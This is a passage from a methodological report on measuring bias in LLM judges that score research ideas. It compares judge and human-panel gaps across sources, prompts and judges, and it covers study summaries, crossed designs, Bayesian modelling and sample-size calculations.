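| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 | The judge is lenient with everything, or the panel is strict with everything |
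| +0.9 | +0.9 | 0 | The judge favours machine-written ideas more than the panel does |
| +0.9 | 0 | 0 | Something particular to the new generator raises the judge's scores |

Subtracting one source's gap from another's gives a difference in differences. For sources A and B:

```
difference in differences = gap(A) − gap(B)
                          = [d(J, A) − d(H, A)] − [d(J, B) − d(H, B)] + noise
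```

Any overall tendency of the judge or the panel to score high or low cancels out, leaving how much more the judge favours A over B than the panel does.

The calculation needs four averages, one from the judge and one from the panel for each source. The test by Bao and colleagues lacks the panel's average for the scientists' own hypotheses. Even with all four averages, compressed scores can make the gap differ between sources if one source is better than the other, so the comparison is easiest to interpret when the panel rates the two about equally.

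### Eight physics projects

Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues made this comparison with research plans in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*. Experts supplied a title, a background paragraph and a goal for each of eight projects. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc who works on the topic wrote a one-page plan, as did mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. The four plans for each project (32 in all) started from the same idea, so they differ only in how they would carry it out and how they describe it.

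Four physicists, all faculty members or senior postdocs, scored every plan from 1 to 5 on four aspects without knowing who had written it. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, did the same using the physicists' rubric. These are the scores averaged over the four aspects.

| Plans written by | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 3.52 | 3.59 | 3.47 |
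| LLMs | 3.51 | 4.47 | 4.41 |

Claude's gap is +0.07 on the human-written plans and +0.96 on the LLM-written ones, a difference in differences of 0.89. ChatGPT's gaps are −0.05 and +0.90, a difference of 0.95. A judge that was lenient with everything would also have given the human-written plans about 4.4.

Compressed scores can't explain the result, because the human reviewers gave both sources nearly the same average. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because each difference is about three standard errors from zero, by a rough calculation from the published standard deviations.

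The table shows the gaps for each writer on the rubric's fourth aspect, which combines feasibility with the timeline and awareness of risks.

| Plans written by | Human reviewers' average | Gap, Claude Opus 4.8 | Gap, ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 3.31 | +0.07 | −0.18 |
| ChatGPT | 3.06 | +1.32 | +1.07 |
| Claude | 3.38 | +0.12 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek | 3.28 | +0.72 | +0.60 |
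| All three LLMs | 3.24 | +0.72 | +0.56 |

For the three LLMs together, the difference in differences is 0.65 with Claude as the judge and 0.74 with ChatGPT, but the results vary widely between the LLMs. Both judges scored the feasibility of ChatGPT's plans more than a point above the human reviewers, but agreed with the reviewers almost exactly about Claude's plans. A general bonus for machine-written text would have raised the scores for Claude's plans too, so the shift in feasibility scores seems to depend on the particular writer. There were only eight plans per writer, but the contrast between ChatGPT's plans and Claude's is about three standard errors. Self-preference doesn't fit this pattern, since the Claude judge scored Claude's plans hardly any higher than the reviewers did.

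In Liu and colleagues' published averages, the judges' bias is smaller for feasibility than for the choice of methods, although they describe it as weakest for methods. On methods, the Claude judge scored the LLM-written plans 0.58 points above the human-written ones, and the ChatGPT judge scored them 0.75 points above. On feasibility, the leads were 0.58 and 0.67. The human reviewers preferred the methods in the human-written plans by 0.26 points, so the difference in differences for methods is 0.84 for Claude and 1.01 for ChatGPT. By this measure, the bias is smallest for feasibility and largest for clarity, where it is 1.04 and 1.13. The clarity figures may be too low, because the judges' scores for the LLM-written plans averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and had little room to rise.

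### Reviewers who guessed first

Each project has only one human-written plan, so the comparison depends on the effort of eight people. The human reviewers gave one of these plans a score of just 2.4. Liu and colleagues found that the reviewers favoured the LLM-written plans most where the human-written plan was weak, with a correlation of −0.95, and that the judges showed the same pattern. They conclude that a few projects drive the judges' bias. However, they correlated the human-written plan's score with the LLM plans' score minus that same score. Given the published spreads, this would produce a correlation of roughly −0.8 to −0.9 even if the scores of the two kinds of plan were unrelated. Their graph of the individual projects shows that the judges' preference for the LLM-written plans exceeded the reviewers' by a nearly constant amount, which suggests instead that the bias is spread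 fairly evenly over the projects.

The human reviewers also co-wrote the paper, and they often disagreed with one another. Before scoring each plan, they had to guess whether a person or an AI had written it. They recognised 79% of the LLM-written plans and 72% of the human-written ones. If guessing "AI" made a reviewer a little harsher, the panel's scores for the LLM-written plans would be too low, and part of the 0.9 difference would come from the reviewers. Liu and colleagues tested the order of the two tasks by having a version of ChatGPT score all the plans before guessing. Its averages were 4.51 for the LLM-written plans and 3.50 for the human-written ones, so the order did not affect its scores, though it might still have affected the human reviewers' scores.

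Both judges correctly identified all 32 plans as human-written or LLM-written, even though the names had been removed and ChatGPT had corrected the grammar of the human-written plans to make the style more uniform. Their scores may therefore reflect the recognised source itself or the features that revealed it. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised only 67% of the LLM-written plans, and it scored the LLM-written plans 4.24 and the human-written plans 3.72. Its difference in differences was 0.53, a smaller bias than the other two judges showed. With only one such model, the smaller bias may be unrelated to the lower recognition rate.

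The result also holds only for the prompt that Liu and colleagues used. Sternlicht and colleagues found that rewording a judge's prompt changes its accuracy on novelty more for generated ideas than for human ones, so another prompt could change the difference in differences. Liu and colleagues' study also can't show how the judges would have scored novelty, because every plan for a project shared one human idea.

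### The same idea in other words

The judges' explanations of their guesses about who wrote each plan suggest which features of the text might raise a score. They associated LLMs with a uniform five-phase structure, exhaustive lists of tools, timelines in round numbers of months and a stock step for managing risks. Several of these features also earn credit under the rubric. A plan earns a 5 for resources if it specifies its datasets, software and computing needs precisely, and a 5 for feasibility if it has a realistic timeline and clearly addresses risks. A judge that applies the rubric literally may give full credit for a stock paragraph about risks that a physicist would discount.

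Researchers can test explanations like this one by keeping the idea the same and changing only the wording. The two versions then replace the two sources in the formula. If people also score both versions, the result shows how much more the wording changes the judge's scores than the human scores. Most studies have left out at least part of the human scoring.

In *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026) used a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, here a shoe and a fork. ChatGPT-4o gave 3,548 answers and 81 psychology students gave 1,265. Two trained people scored the originality of each answer from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT-4o scored the same answers with the same instructions. The researchers then cut every answer down to its core idea, and ChatGPT-4o scored those versions too.

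| Ideas from | Human raters, full answers | ChatGPT-4o, full answers | ChatGPT-4o, core ideas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o | 1.99 | 3.49 | 2.06 |
| Less original half of students | 1.96 | 2.37 | 2.04 |
| More original half of students | 2.11 | 3.07 | 2.78 |

On full answers, the judge scored its own ideas 1.50 points higher than human raters did, and the students' ideas about 0.7 points higher (the average of the two halves). The gap was therefore about 0.8 points larger for the judge's own ideas.

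Cutting the answers to their core ideas lowered the judge's scores for its own ideas by 1.43 points and those for the students' ideas by only about 0.3. After the cuts, the judge scored its own ideas no higher than those of the less original students. So most of its apparent preference for its own ideas came from the extra detail in its answers.

The human raters didn't score the core ideas, and they too might have scored them lower than the full answers. But their average for ChatGPT's full answers was 1.99 on a scale that starts at 1, so it could have fallen by at most 0.99. The judge's drop would still have been at least 0.4 points larger. The human raters also gave 94% of all answers a 2, so they hardly distinguished between the ideas.

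Cutting can also remove part of the idea. Domanti and colleagues quote an answer that suggests filling a shoe with sand, pebbles and a toothpick rake. After cutting, only the core idea, "Portable Zen Garden", remains. Someone who reads only those three words has to work out what the shoe is for.

The cuts had less effect on the scores from OCSAI and CLAUS, two specialised models trained on human originality ratings. OCSAI scored ChatGPT's full answers about 0.2 points above the students' average, and the core ideas about 0.14 above. For CLAUS, a difference of about 0.3 shrank to zero. Domanti and colleagues conclude that the bias disappeared for all three scorers, because the more original students overtook ChatGPT. However, they split the students separately for each scorer, so the "more original" half was the half that the same scorer had rated highest. When ChatGPT is compared with all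 the students, most of its lead in OCSAI's scores remains.

In a similar experiment, Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban, in *AI is Misled by GenAI*, reworded answers from seven LLMs to make them less verbose while keeping the core ideas. They scored both versions, along with answers from 30 people, using OCSAI, CLAUS and two tools that measure how far an answer's meaning is from the object. The LLMs' median lead over the people in originality was 1.46 standard deviations with the original wording and 0.80 with the "humanized" wording. Style accounts for a little under half of the lead. The rest may be real originality or a bias towards the content of the ideas, and automatic scores can't separate the two. None of the four tools is a general-purpose model following a prompt, so LLM judges may react differently.

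### Research ideas with added hype

*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciStyleBench, built from the research ideas in 600 papers at two machine-learning conferences. An LLM rewrote each idea in different styles, with separate versions that were longer, presented a grand vision, were overconfident, stressed novelty or stressed practical uses. Other versions changed the substance by removing the idea's support, adding a logical flaw or adding useful information.

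Their main measure, the Style Bias Index, compares the styled versions with a plain paraphrase:

```
Style Bias Index = average of | score(styled version) − score(paraphrase) |
```

The published formula also subtracts the score of a third, neutral version from both terms, but that score cancels out. Across four general-purpose judges, the index averaged 0.57 points, with 1.19 for clarity and 0.70 for feasibility. A change in style can reasonably affect clarity, but it shouldn't affect whether anyone could carry out the idea.

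The index has no direction, so it can't show whether hype raises or lowers feasibility scores. It also counts random variation as bias. A judge whose scores fluctuate by half a point after any change to the text would have a clearly positive index without favouring any style.

Some judges were much steadier than others. When the judges saw no related papers, the index was 1.35 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.31 for Qwen3.5 27B. A low index doesn't prove good judgment, because a judge that gives every idea the same score has an index of zero. Ji and colleagues also counted how often a judge gave the version with better substance a higher score. The four judges did so in only 50% of pairs on average, with ties counting as failures. Telling the judges to allow for style before scoring didn't lower the index, which went from 0.57 to 0.58.

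Two people compared 320 rewritten ideas with their originals to check the rewriting. They found the same substance in 93% of pairs and the same quality in 91%. Equal quality fell to 82.5% for the version that combined a grand vision with claims of novelty and practical value, so some of the judges' reactions to that version may be justified. The check also provides some of the missing human evidence, because an average shift of 0.7 points in feasibility is hard to attribute to the ideas themselves if people see no difference in quality in nine out of ten pairs.

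Restyling also changed which ideas would have been selected. About 5% of the top 5 and 16% of the top 30 differed from those in the ranking of the plain versions.

*InsightPro* describes a system that writes a short card for each research idea and then expands it into a longer plan, keeping the problem, claim and mechanism fixed. Judges scored the longer versions higher for soundness and proposal quality, and the paper concludes that these two scores mainly reflect how detailed the description is. Some of the increase may be deserved, because the longer plans add design choices, examples and a way to test the idea. When methods are compared, one that produces longer outputs can therefore score higher on soundness without producing better ideas.

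### When two gaps look alike

Sometimes the gaps for two sources are both positive and fairly similar. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, 162 participants worked with a GPT or a Claude model on three tasks: recreating a picture, writing a message to an employer and making up funny acronyms. GPT-5 scored the results from 1 to 5, and three human raters per task scored a random sample of 54 results using the same rubric.

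| Results produced with | GPT-5 as judge | Human raters | Reported gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT models | 3.85 | 3.52 | +0.33 |
| Claude models | 3.56 | 3.40 | +0.15 |

The judge scores both families higher than the raters do, as a generally lenient judge would. The difference in differences is 0.18 (p = 0.07), which is not significant at the usual 5% threshold. If the judge's shift were the same for both families, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time.

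The two gaps may still differ. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the p-value, runs from about −0.01 to 0.37. The data are therefore compatible with a judge that treats both families alike and with one that gives GPT results more than a third of a point extra. To conclude that the gaps are practically equal, the study would need an equivalence test, like those Bao and colleagues ran wherever their conclusions depended on the absence of an effect. If we count differences below 0.2 points as negligible, the 90% interval would have to lie between −0.2 and 0.2. It runs from about 0.02 to 0.34, so the test doesn't show that the gaps are practically equal.

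The sample was also small for this question. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.18 would have required about two and a half times as many rated results. The picture task could contribute little to a difference between the families, because the same image generator drew the pictures for both and the GPT or Claude model only refined the request.

An effect of this size can matter even when it isn't significant. Over all 162 participants, the judge scored GPT results 0.15 points higher than Claude results, a significant difference (p = 0.006). If the judge really does overrate GPT results by 0.18 points more than Claude results, that would account for the whole difference. This wouldn't affect the study's main conclusions, because they concern what participants had been told about their model, and the two families were equally represented in each of those groups. But it could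 mislead someone who used the same scores to decide which family produces better work.

### New idea generators and their baselines

Papers that introduce an idea generator usually compare it with older systems, so they are useful for comparing the gap across methods. *Debate as Reward* reports both judge and expert scores for its own generator and six baselines. The judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, scored ideas for questions taken from conference papers and from the outputs of an earlier system. The experts scored ideas for 30 open questions from PhD candidates. We averaged the judge's mean scores over its three sets of questions, then subtracted the experts' mean scores.

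| Method | Gap, novelty | Gap, feasibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New generator | +0.76 | +0.85 |
| Same model without the training | +0.82 | +0.78 |
| Same model trained on paper abstracts | +0.74 | +0.94 |
| GPT Researcher | +1.57 | +0.76 |
| ResearchAgent | +1.58 | +1.11 |
| AI Scientist v2 | +1.41 | +0.88 |
| LDC | +1.32 | +1.15 |

All fourteen gaps are positive, so the high scores are not specific to the new generator. The size of the gaps is unreliable because the judge and the experts scored ideas for different questions. If the PhD candidates' questions led to weaker ideas from every method, all the gaps would be too large. That error would cancel when we subtract one method's gap from another's.

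On novelty, the judge was about 0.6 to 0.8 points more generous to the four published systems than to the new generator. This reduced the new generator's lead over the best published system from 0.81 points on the experts' scores to 0.15 on the judge's. A bias that depends on the source can therefore work against a new method as well as for it.

The feasibility gaps are too unstable to compare between methods. The judge's average for AI Scientist v2 was 4.24 on one set of questions and 3.34 on another, a larger difference than between any two methods' gaps. The experts gave their highest average feasibility score, 3.29, to the model without the training, and gave the new generator 3.13. This weakens the case that the judge underrated the new generator's ideas.

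The table has no human-written ideas, so the part of the gap that all seven methods share could come from the judge being lenient toward all ideas or only toward machine-written ones. The generators also ran on a smaller Qwen model, so the judge's preference for its own model family could have raised every score.

Comparing two LLM judges' scores can show that a judge favors or penalizes particular methods, even without a human panel. In *InsightPro*, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored the novelty of ideas from eleven systems on a scale from 0 to 5. These are their average scores for two of the baselines, which both used the same DeepSeek model.

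| Judge | IdeaScientist | Chain-of-Ideas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.77 | 3.25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.28 | 2.71 |

Astra puts Chain-of-Ideas ahead of IdeaScientist by 0.48 points, while Opus puts IdeaScientist ahead by 0.57. At least one judge would be off by more than half a point, whatever difference a human panel found between the two systems. General leniency can't cause this error, because it would raise both systems' scores equally.

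When both used the same DeepSeek model, the best version of *InsightPro* led the strongest baseline in novelty by 0.31 points with Astra as the judge and by 0.10 with Opus. Both leads are smaller than the disagreement about the two baselines. Both judges put *InsightPro* first, which counts in its favour, but they could share a preference for something in its outputs. Experts also scored 72 ideas from six of the systems, so the study has the data to check this by calculating the signed gap between judge and expert scores for each of those systems.

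## How do the controls combine into one test?

Changing only the judge, only the prompt or only the method leaves some explanations open. For example, if a second judge shows the same gap, the human panel may be strict, or both judges may favour machine-written text. A crossed design varies all three in one study. Every judge scores outputs from every method with every prompt, and a human panel scores a sample from every method. Liu and colleagues' physics study used most of this design, but with only one prompt.

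### What to collect

The smallest useful version has three methods, two judges and two prompts.

The test compares ideas from the new generator, an older baseline generator, and human authors, all working from the same list of topics. If possible, both generators should run on the same language model, so that any difference between them comes from the procedure and not the model.

The judges should come from different model families. If one judge shares a family with the generators' model and the other doesn't, the design can also detect whether a judge favors output from its own family. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends discounting judges whose outputs are highly correlated, which is a reason not to count two versions of one model as two judges.

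One prompt can be the team's usual one. The other should change something that might cause the gap, such as how strict the instructions are or whether they mention expert reviewers. The team should finalize both prompts before it sees the human scores. The Chrome for Developers guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* advises developers to refine a judge's prompt until its verdicts match human labels, and then to test it on new inputs. In a crossed design, the team should refine the prompt on outputs from all three methods, because a prompt tuned on one generator's ideas may match human scores only for that generator.

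The human panel uses the same rubric as the judges to score a random sample of outputs from each method. The outputs are in mixed order, and raters don't know which method produced each one. Each rater should score outputs from every method, so that a strict rater lowers all three averages. Having raters score a few outputs again later in the study will show whether their standards have drifted.

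This gives three human averages and twelve judge averages, and so twelve gaps. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the National University of Singapore, is a larger example of crossing judges and methods. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 programs, and each model judged the feedback from all fourteen. The researchers then used five human-annotated datasets to estimate how often each judge accepted valid feedback and rejected invalid feedback. Using this small amount of human data reduced the maximum error to 1.2%, about half that of their best ensemble of all fourteen judges.

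### One term for each question

The equation from the start of this report needs two more terms for the prompt. For rater r, prompt p and output o from method k:

```
score(r, p, o) = q(o) + b(r) + w(r, p) + d(r, k) + v(r, p, k) + e
```

As before, q is the output's quality, b is the rater's general shift, d is the extra shift for one method and e is noise. The new terms are w, which is how far a prompt moves all of a judge's scores, and v, which is how far it changes the judge's preference for one method. We need v because Sternlicht and colleagues found that rewording a question could reverse a judge's preference between human and generated ideas. The human raters have only one set of instructions, so their w and v are zero.

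| Question | Term |
| --- | --- |
| Is the judge more lenient than the panel? | b(J) − b(H) |
| Is one judge more lenient than the other? | b(J1) − b(J2) |
| Does the wording move all scores? | w(J, p1) − w(J, p2) |
| Does the judge favour method A over B more than the panel does? | [d(J, A) − d(J, B)] − [d(H, A) − d(H, B)] |
| Does that preference depend on the wording? | v(J, p1, A) − v(J, p1, B), compared with the same difference for p2 |

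Only differences matter, so the analyst can choose the zero points. A convenient choice is to set b to zero for the panel, d to zero for human authors, and w and v to zero for the usual prompt. With that prompt, the gap on the human authors' ideas then estimates b(J), and the additional gap on the new method's ideas estimates d(J, new). This also assumes that the panel has no preference between sources, which the design can't test.

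Running each judge and prompt several times helps separate unreliable scoring from disagreement with human raters. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that existing evidence rarely shows which of the two makes judges fail. The variation between runs measures the unreliability, and any gap between judge and human scores that remains after averaging the runs is part of the disagreement.

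The term for the judge, b, and the term for the judge's preferences, d, can behave quite differently. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) compared judges with different character training. A judge's character shifted its scores on identical stories, so b differed between the judges. But the judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family, so that part of d was small.

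### Three invented judges

Suppose the panel and three judges give these average novelty scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Scorer | New method | Baseline | Human authors | Gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human panel | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 | – |
| Judge A | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.6 | +0.8, +0.8, +0.8 |
| Judge B | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.9 | +1.1, +0.9, +0.1 |
| Judge C | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.9 | +1.1, +0.1, +0.1 |

Judge A is lenient with everything. Judge B favours machine-written text, and judge C favours the new method. If the panel had scored only the new method's ideas, B and C would have looked identical, with a gap of 1.1 each.

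The three biases distort the comparisons by different amounts. The panel scores the new method 0.4 points above the baseline and 0.2 above the human authors. Judge A reproduces both leads exactly. Judge B's lead over the baseline is nearly right at 0.6, but its lead over the human authors is 1.2. Judge C exaggerates both leads, at 1.4 and 1.2. So a team could use judge B to compare two generators, but not to claim that a generator beats human authors.

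Now suppose the team adds a strict prompt and a fourth judge, D.

| Judge and prompt | Gap, new method | Gap, baseline | Gap, human authors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C, usual prompt | +1.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| C, strict prompt | +0.3 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| D, usual prompt | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| D, strict prompt | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

The strict prompt lowers all of judge C's scores by 0.8, so w is −0.8 and v is zero. Judge C still favours the new method by a full point and still scores it 1.4 points above the baseline. A team that looked only at the new method would miss this, because it would see the gap shrink from 1.1 to 0.3 and might think the prompt had nearly fixed the judge. Judge D hardly favours either method with either prompt, so the extra point comes from how judge C scores something in the new method's outputs.

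### Reading the pattern of gaps

| Pattern | Likely reading |
| --- | --- |
| The gap is positive and similar for all methods, judges and prompts | The judges are lenient with everything, or the panel is strict with everything |
| It is larger for both generators than for human authors | The judge favours machine-written text more than the panel does |
| It is larger for the new method alone | Something in that method's outputs raises the judge's scores |
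| It is larger for every method with one of the judges | That judge is the more lenient one |
| It is larger for a generator only when a related model is the judge | Self-preference or family preference |
| It moves equally for all methods when the prompt changes | The wording affects the judge's general level |
| It moves for only one method when the prompt changes | The wording affects the judge's preference between methods |
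| It is larger for whichever method the panel scores lower | The judge may be compressing its scores |
| It is smaller for a method that often gets the top score | A ceiling effect may be hiding part of the gap |

More than one row can apply. If both generators run on a GPT model and the only judge is another GPT model, a preference for machine-written text and a preference for the judge's own model family produce the same pattern, so scores from the unrelated judge are needed to tell them apart. The two rows about the scale also need to be ruled out before interpreting a difference between methods as a preference.

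### Fitting the whole model at once

Averages are enough to read these patterns, but they don't handle the end of the scale well, and it is awkward to combine the uncertainty from outputs, raters and judges by hand. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute that estimates all the terms together. For a score scale with several steps, its basic form is:

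```
log-odds(score above j) = φ − c(j)
φ = overall level + grader + method + (grader × method)
```

A grader is either a person or an LLM judge. The model estimates each cutpoint c(j), the boundary between scores j and j + 1, from the data. Like the Rasch model, it puts leniency on a scale with no upper limit. The grader term corresponds to b, and the combined term for grader and method corresponds to d. For the crossed design, an analyst would add the two prompt terms and a term for each output's quality. The framework allows such additions, and Dubois and colleagues add terms for the question and the length of the answer.

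The method is Bayesian, so the analyst states how large each term is likely to be before seeing any scores. Dubois and colleagues give most terms a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so the model estimates a very large bias only when the evidence is strong. The software combines these assumptions with the scores and returns a range of plausible values for each term. A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model and the starting assumptions are right. For example, the analyst could report that judge C's preference for the new method is 1.4 on the log-odds scale, with an interval from 0.9 to 1.9. Few readers can picture log-odds, so the analyst then simulates scores from the fitted model with and without the preference and reports the difference in points.

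The analyst decides whether a term belongs in the model by fitting versions with and without it and comparing how well they predict held-out scores. If the version with the grader-and-method term predicts no better, the data contain little evidence of source-dependent bias.

The framework can also treat people and LLM judges as two groups, each with its own average severity and spread. This tests whether LLM judges differ from people in general. It also shares information within each group, so a rater who scored only ten outputs doesn't get an extreme severity estimate by chance. With only two LLM judges, though, the data provide little information about how widely such judges vary, and the estimate of that variation depends largely on the starting assumptions.

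Researchers can also use the fitted model to find out why agreement is low. In one example, the graders' Krippendorff's alpha was below zero. Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's overall tendency to score high or low from the fitted model, simulated new scores and recalculated alpha. It rose substantially, so most of the disagreement had come from some graders scoring consistently higher than others.

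The comparison to use in the crossed design is the difference in differences between judge and panel, which is how much more the judge favors one method over another than the panel does. The self-preference example includes a term for each method and a separate value for each pair of grader and method. The data can't fully separate these, because raising every grader's value for method A has the same effect as raising method A's own term. A single value therefore depends partly on the starting assumptions. The difference in differences avoids this problem because anything all graders share cancels.

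The published models also use the same cutpoints for all graders, which assumes that a judge uses the scale exactly as people do apart from a shift. If a judge instead compresses its scores into the upper middle of the scale, the model may then estimate a preference for the weaker method. It would help to give judges and people separate cutpoints, as Sachdeva and Boudol did with their nine LLMs.

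*Skewed Score* uses only simulated scores, so it is a guide to the analysis and provides no evidence about real judges. In most of its examples, the LLM judge is stricter than the human raters. The code is in HiBayes, an open-source package.

### How many outputs?

The sample size depends on the standard deviation of the judge–human differences, which a small pilot study can estimate. The usual target is 80% power, an 80% chance of finding a gap if it really has the assumed size, with a 5% significance threshold:

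```
outputs needed for one gap                   = 7.85 × SD² / gap²
outputs per method to compare two gaps       = 2 × 7.85 × SD² / difference²
```

The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, calculated before rounding those two numbers. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If the standard deviation is 1.2, detecting a gap of 0.3 takes 7.85 × 1.44 / 0.09, or about 126 outputs. Detecting a difference of 0.3 between two methods' gaps takes about 251 outputs per method, or 502 in total, because both gaps are uncertain.

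With the same standard deviation, smaller studies can detect only larger effects.

| Outputs per method | Smallest gap found with 80% power | Smallest difference between two gaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 60 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| 126 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 251 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

A preference as strong as judge C's would show up with 30 outputs per method. Judge B's gaps for the two generators differ by only 0.2, and detecting that difference reliably would take about 565 outputs per method.

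Human ratings are the expensive part of the test. Three methods with 251 outputs each and two raters per output require 1,506 ratings, which would cost $37,650 at the $25 per review that Si and colleagues paid. With 60 outputs per method, the cost would be $9,000.

Using the same topics for every method can reduce the number of topics needed. If a topic makes the judge overrate both methods' ideas, the error partly cancels when we compare them. With a correlation of 0.3 between the two methods' differences, about 176 topics would be enough instead of 251. But testing all three pairs of methods creates three chances of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% threshold by three to allow for this raises the number from 251 to about 335.

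A team with a fixed budget also has to choose between more outputs and more raters per output. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) introduces a framework for this choice. Suppose that, with two raters per output, half of the variance of 1.44 comes from noise in the human average. Detecting a mean gap of 0.3 then takes 189 outputs with one rater each, 126 with two, or 95 with four. These designs require 189, 252 and 380 ratings, so one rater per output is the most efficient choice if outputs are plentiful. Some outputs still need several raters so that the team can measure how much raters disagree.

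These calculations assume a fixed panel, and adding more outputs can't correct for a panel that happens to be strict. Comparisons between methods are less affected by a panel's strictness.

### Showing that gaps are equal

To conclude that a judge is lenient with everything, a team has to show that the gap between the judge's scores and human scores is about the same for all methods. This requires an equivalence test on the difference between the methods' gaps.

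The margin should depend on what the team plans to do with the scores. If the team would act on a lead of 0.4 points between two methods, a margin of 0.2 ensures that bias can't account for more than half of that lead. The 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely within the margin, which rules out a larger difference in each direction at the 5% level.

Suppose the gaps for the new method and the baseline differ by 0.05, and the standard deviation is still 1.2. With 60 outputs per method, the 90% interval runs from about −0.31 to 0.41. The difference is not significant, but it could be as large as 0.3, so the study hasn't shown that the gaps are equal. With 251 outputs per method, the interval runs from −0.13 to 0.23, which is within a margin of 0.3 but not 0.2.

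Showing equivalence usually takes more data than detecting a difference of the same size. If the true difference is zero, 80% power requires about 274 outputs per method for a margin of 0.3 and about 617 for a margin of 0.2. To claim that all three methods have equal gaps, every pair has to pass the equivalence test. Because every pair has to pass, the significance threshold for each one doesn't need to be stricter, but the chance that all three pass is lower than the chance that a single pair does.

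The version in *Skewed Score* requires the credible interval to fall inside a region of practical equivalence. Dubois and colleagues mention a common choice, −0.18 to 0.18 on the log-odds scale. On a five-point scale with cutpoints at −2, −0.7, 0.7 and 2, a shift of 0.18 is only about 0.12 points for an average output, so few studies of research ideas would be large enough to pass. They also apply the region to the grader coefficient, which in their two-grader model is half the difference between judge and human. It is better to apply the region to the difference itself, because otherwise the test will accept a gap twice as large as intended.

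### Common faults

Many studies collect human scores only for the new method, often because the researchers want to validate their own results. This gives them a single gap between judge and human scores, which fits all of the first three rows in the table of patterns. They could move half of the human ratings to other methods without collecting more, although this would make the gap for the new method less precise.

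Using a single judge is nearly as common, although Yang, Hou and Yang show that scores can shift when only the judge changes. Studies should also record the judge's exact version, since the provider may replace it before anyone repeats the work.

Ceiling effects are easier to prevent than to correct. If a pilot shows that a judge gives most of a method's outputs a 5, a longer scale or a harder rubric will leave more room for their scores to differ. The human panel then has to use the same scale and rubric.

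If the judge and the panel use different rubrics, their scores can differ without any bias. The same can happen when they score different outputs, as in *Debate as Reward*, and the paired calculation is then impossible.

### Google's audit method

In October 2026, Google published a three-part method for auditing LLM judges, which Lagonsin (2026) describes in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. Teams first have the judge score the same output several times, and large swings in the scores suggest an ambiguous rubric. They then compare its scores with those of human experts, using measures that correct for chance agreement. Finally, they use several evaluators, either giving each one a single criterion or running at least two different models on the same output.

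The second part targets leniency. If 95 of 100 test answers are valid, a judge that approves all 100 agrees with the experts 95% of the time while detecting no errors. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is zero for this judge. Norman (2026) found that raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa across 21 judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat answers. But a gap of this size doesn't show that a judge is lenient. If two verdicts are equally common and the judge isn't lenient, 65% agreement gives a kappa of 0.30, a gap of 35 points.

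The audit checks whether a judge is good enough to use, while the crossed design is meant to show why its scores are high. As Lagonsin describes it, Google's method includes neither a signed gap nor a comparison of gaps across methods. Judge C might therefore pass all three parts of the audit. Its scores could be perfectly repeatable, and it would agree well with experts if the test set contained only human-written and baseline ideas. A second model that also favors the new method would confirm its verdicts. Adding the new method's ideas to the test set would probably lower the chance-corrected agreement, but the team would still have to compute the gap for each method to find out why.

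Scoring each criterion separately may help stop polished writing from raising unrelated scores, but it doesn't prevent leniency. Tutone and colleagues' story judge used a separate prompt for each dimension and still gave higher scores than the volunteers did.

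## What can the scores still be used for once the bias is known?

A biased judge can still compare methods correctly if its bias is the same for all of them. Subtracting one method's average score from another's shows why:

```
judge(A) − judge(B) = [human(A) − human(B)] + [gap(A) − gap(B)]
```

If the judge scores A and B higher than the panel does by the same amount, A's lead is the same for both. If the judge scores A 0.9 higher and B 0.4 higher, it adds half a point to A's lead, so A comes out ahead even if the panel prefers B by 0.3.

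| Use | Same shift for every source | Shift depends on the source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking similar systems | Works | Works if the shift happens to be the same for these systems |
| Comparing machine with human work | Works | Fails unless each side has its own correction |
| Applying a pass mark | Works after moving the mark by the shift | Needs a separate mark for each source |
| Reporting an absolute level | Works after subtracting the shift | Needs a separate correction for each source |

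A judge's bias will often shift the scores of two settings of one generator by the same amount if their proposals have the same format. Sharing a language model isn't enough to ensure an equal shift. In *InsightPro*, two systems ran on the same DeepSeek model, but the score difference between them varied by about a point depending on which of two judges scored them.

A team can raise the judge's pass mark to correct for the bias, but only as far as the scale allows. If the judge scores ideas 0.9 higher than people do, and the team wants ideas that people would score at least 3.5, the judge's pass mark should be 4.4. A human pass mark of 4.2 would require a judge's pass mark of 5.1, which is above the maximum on a five-point scale.

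### Correcting an average with a human-scored sample

To report how good a method's ideas are, a team can have the judge score all of them and people score a random sample:

```
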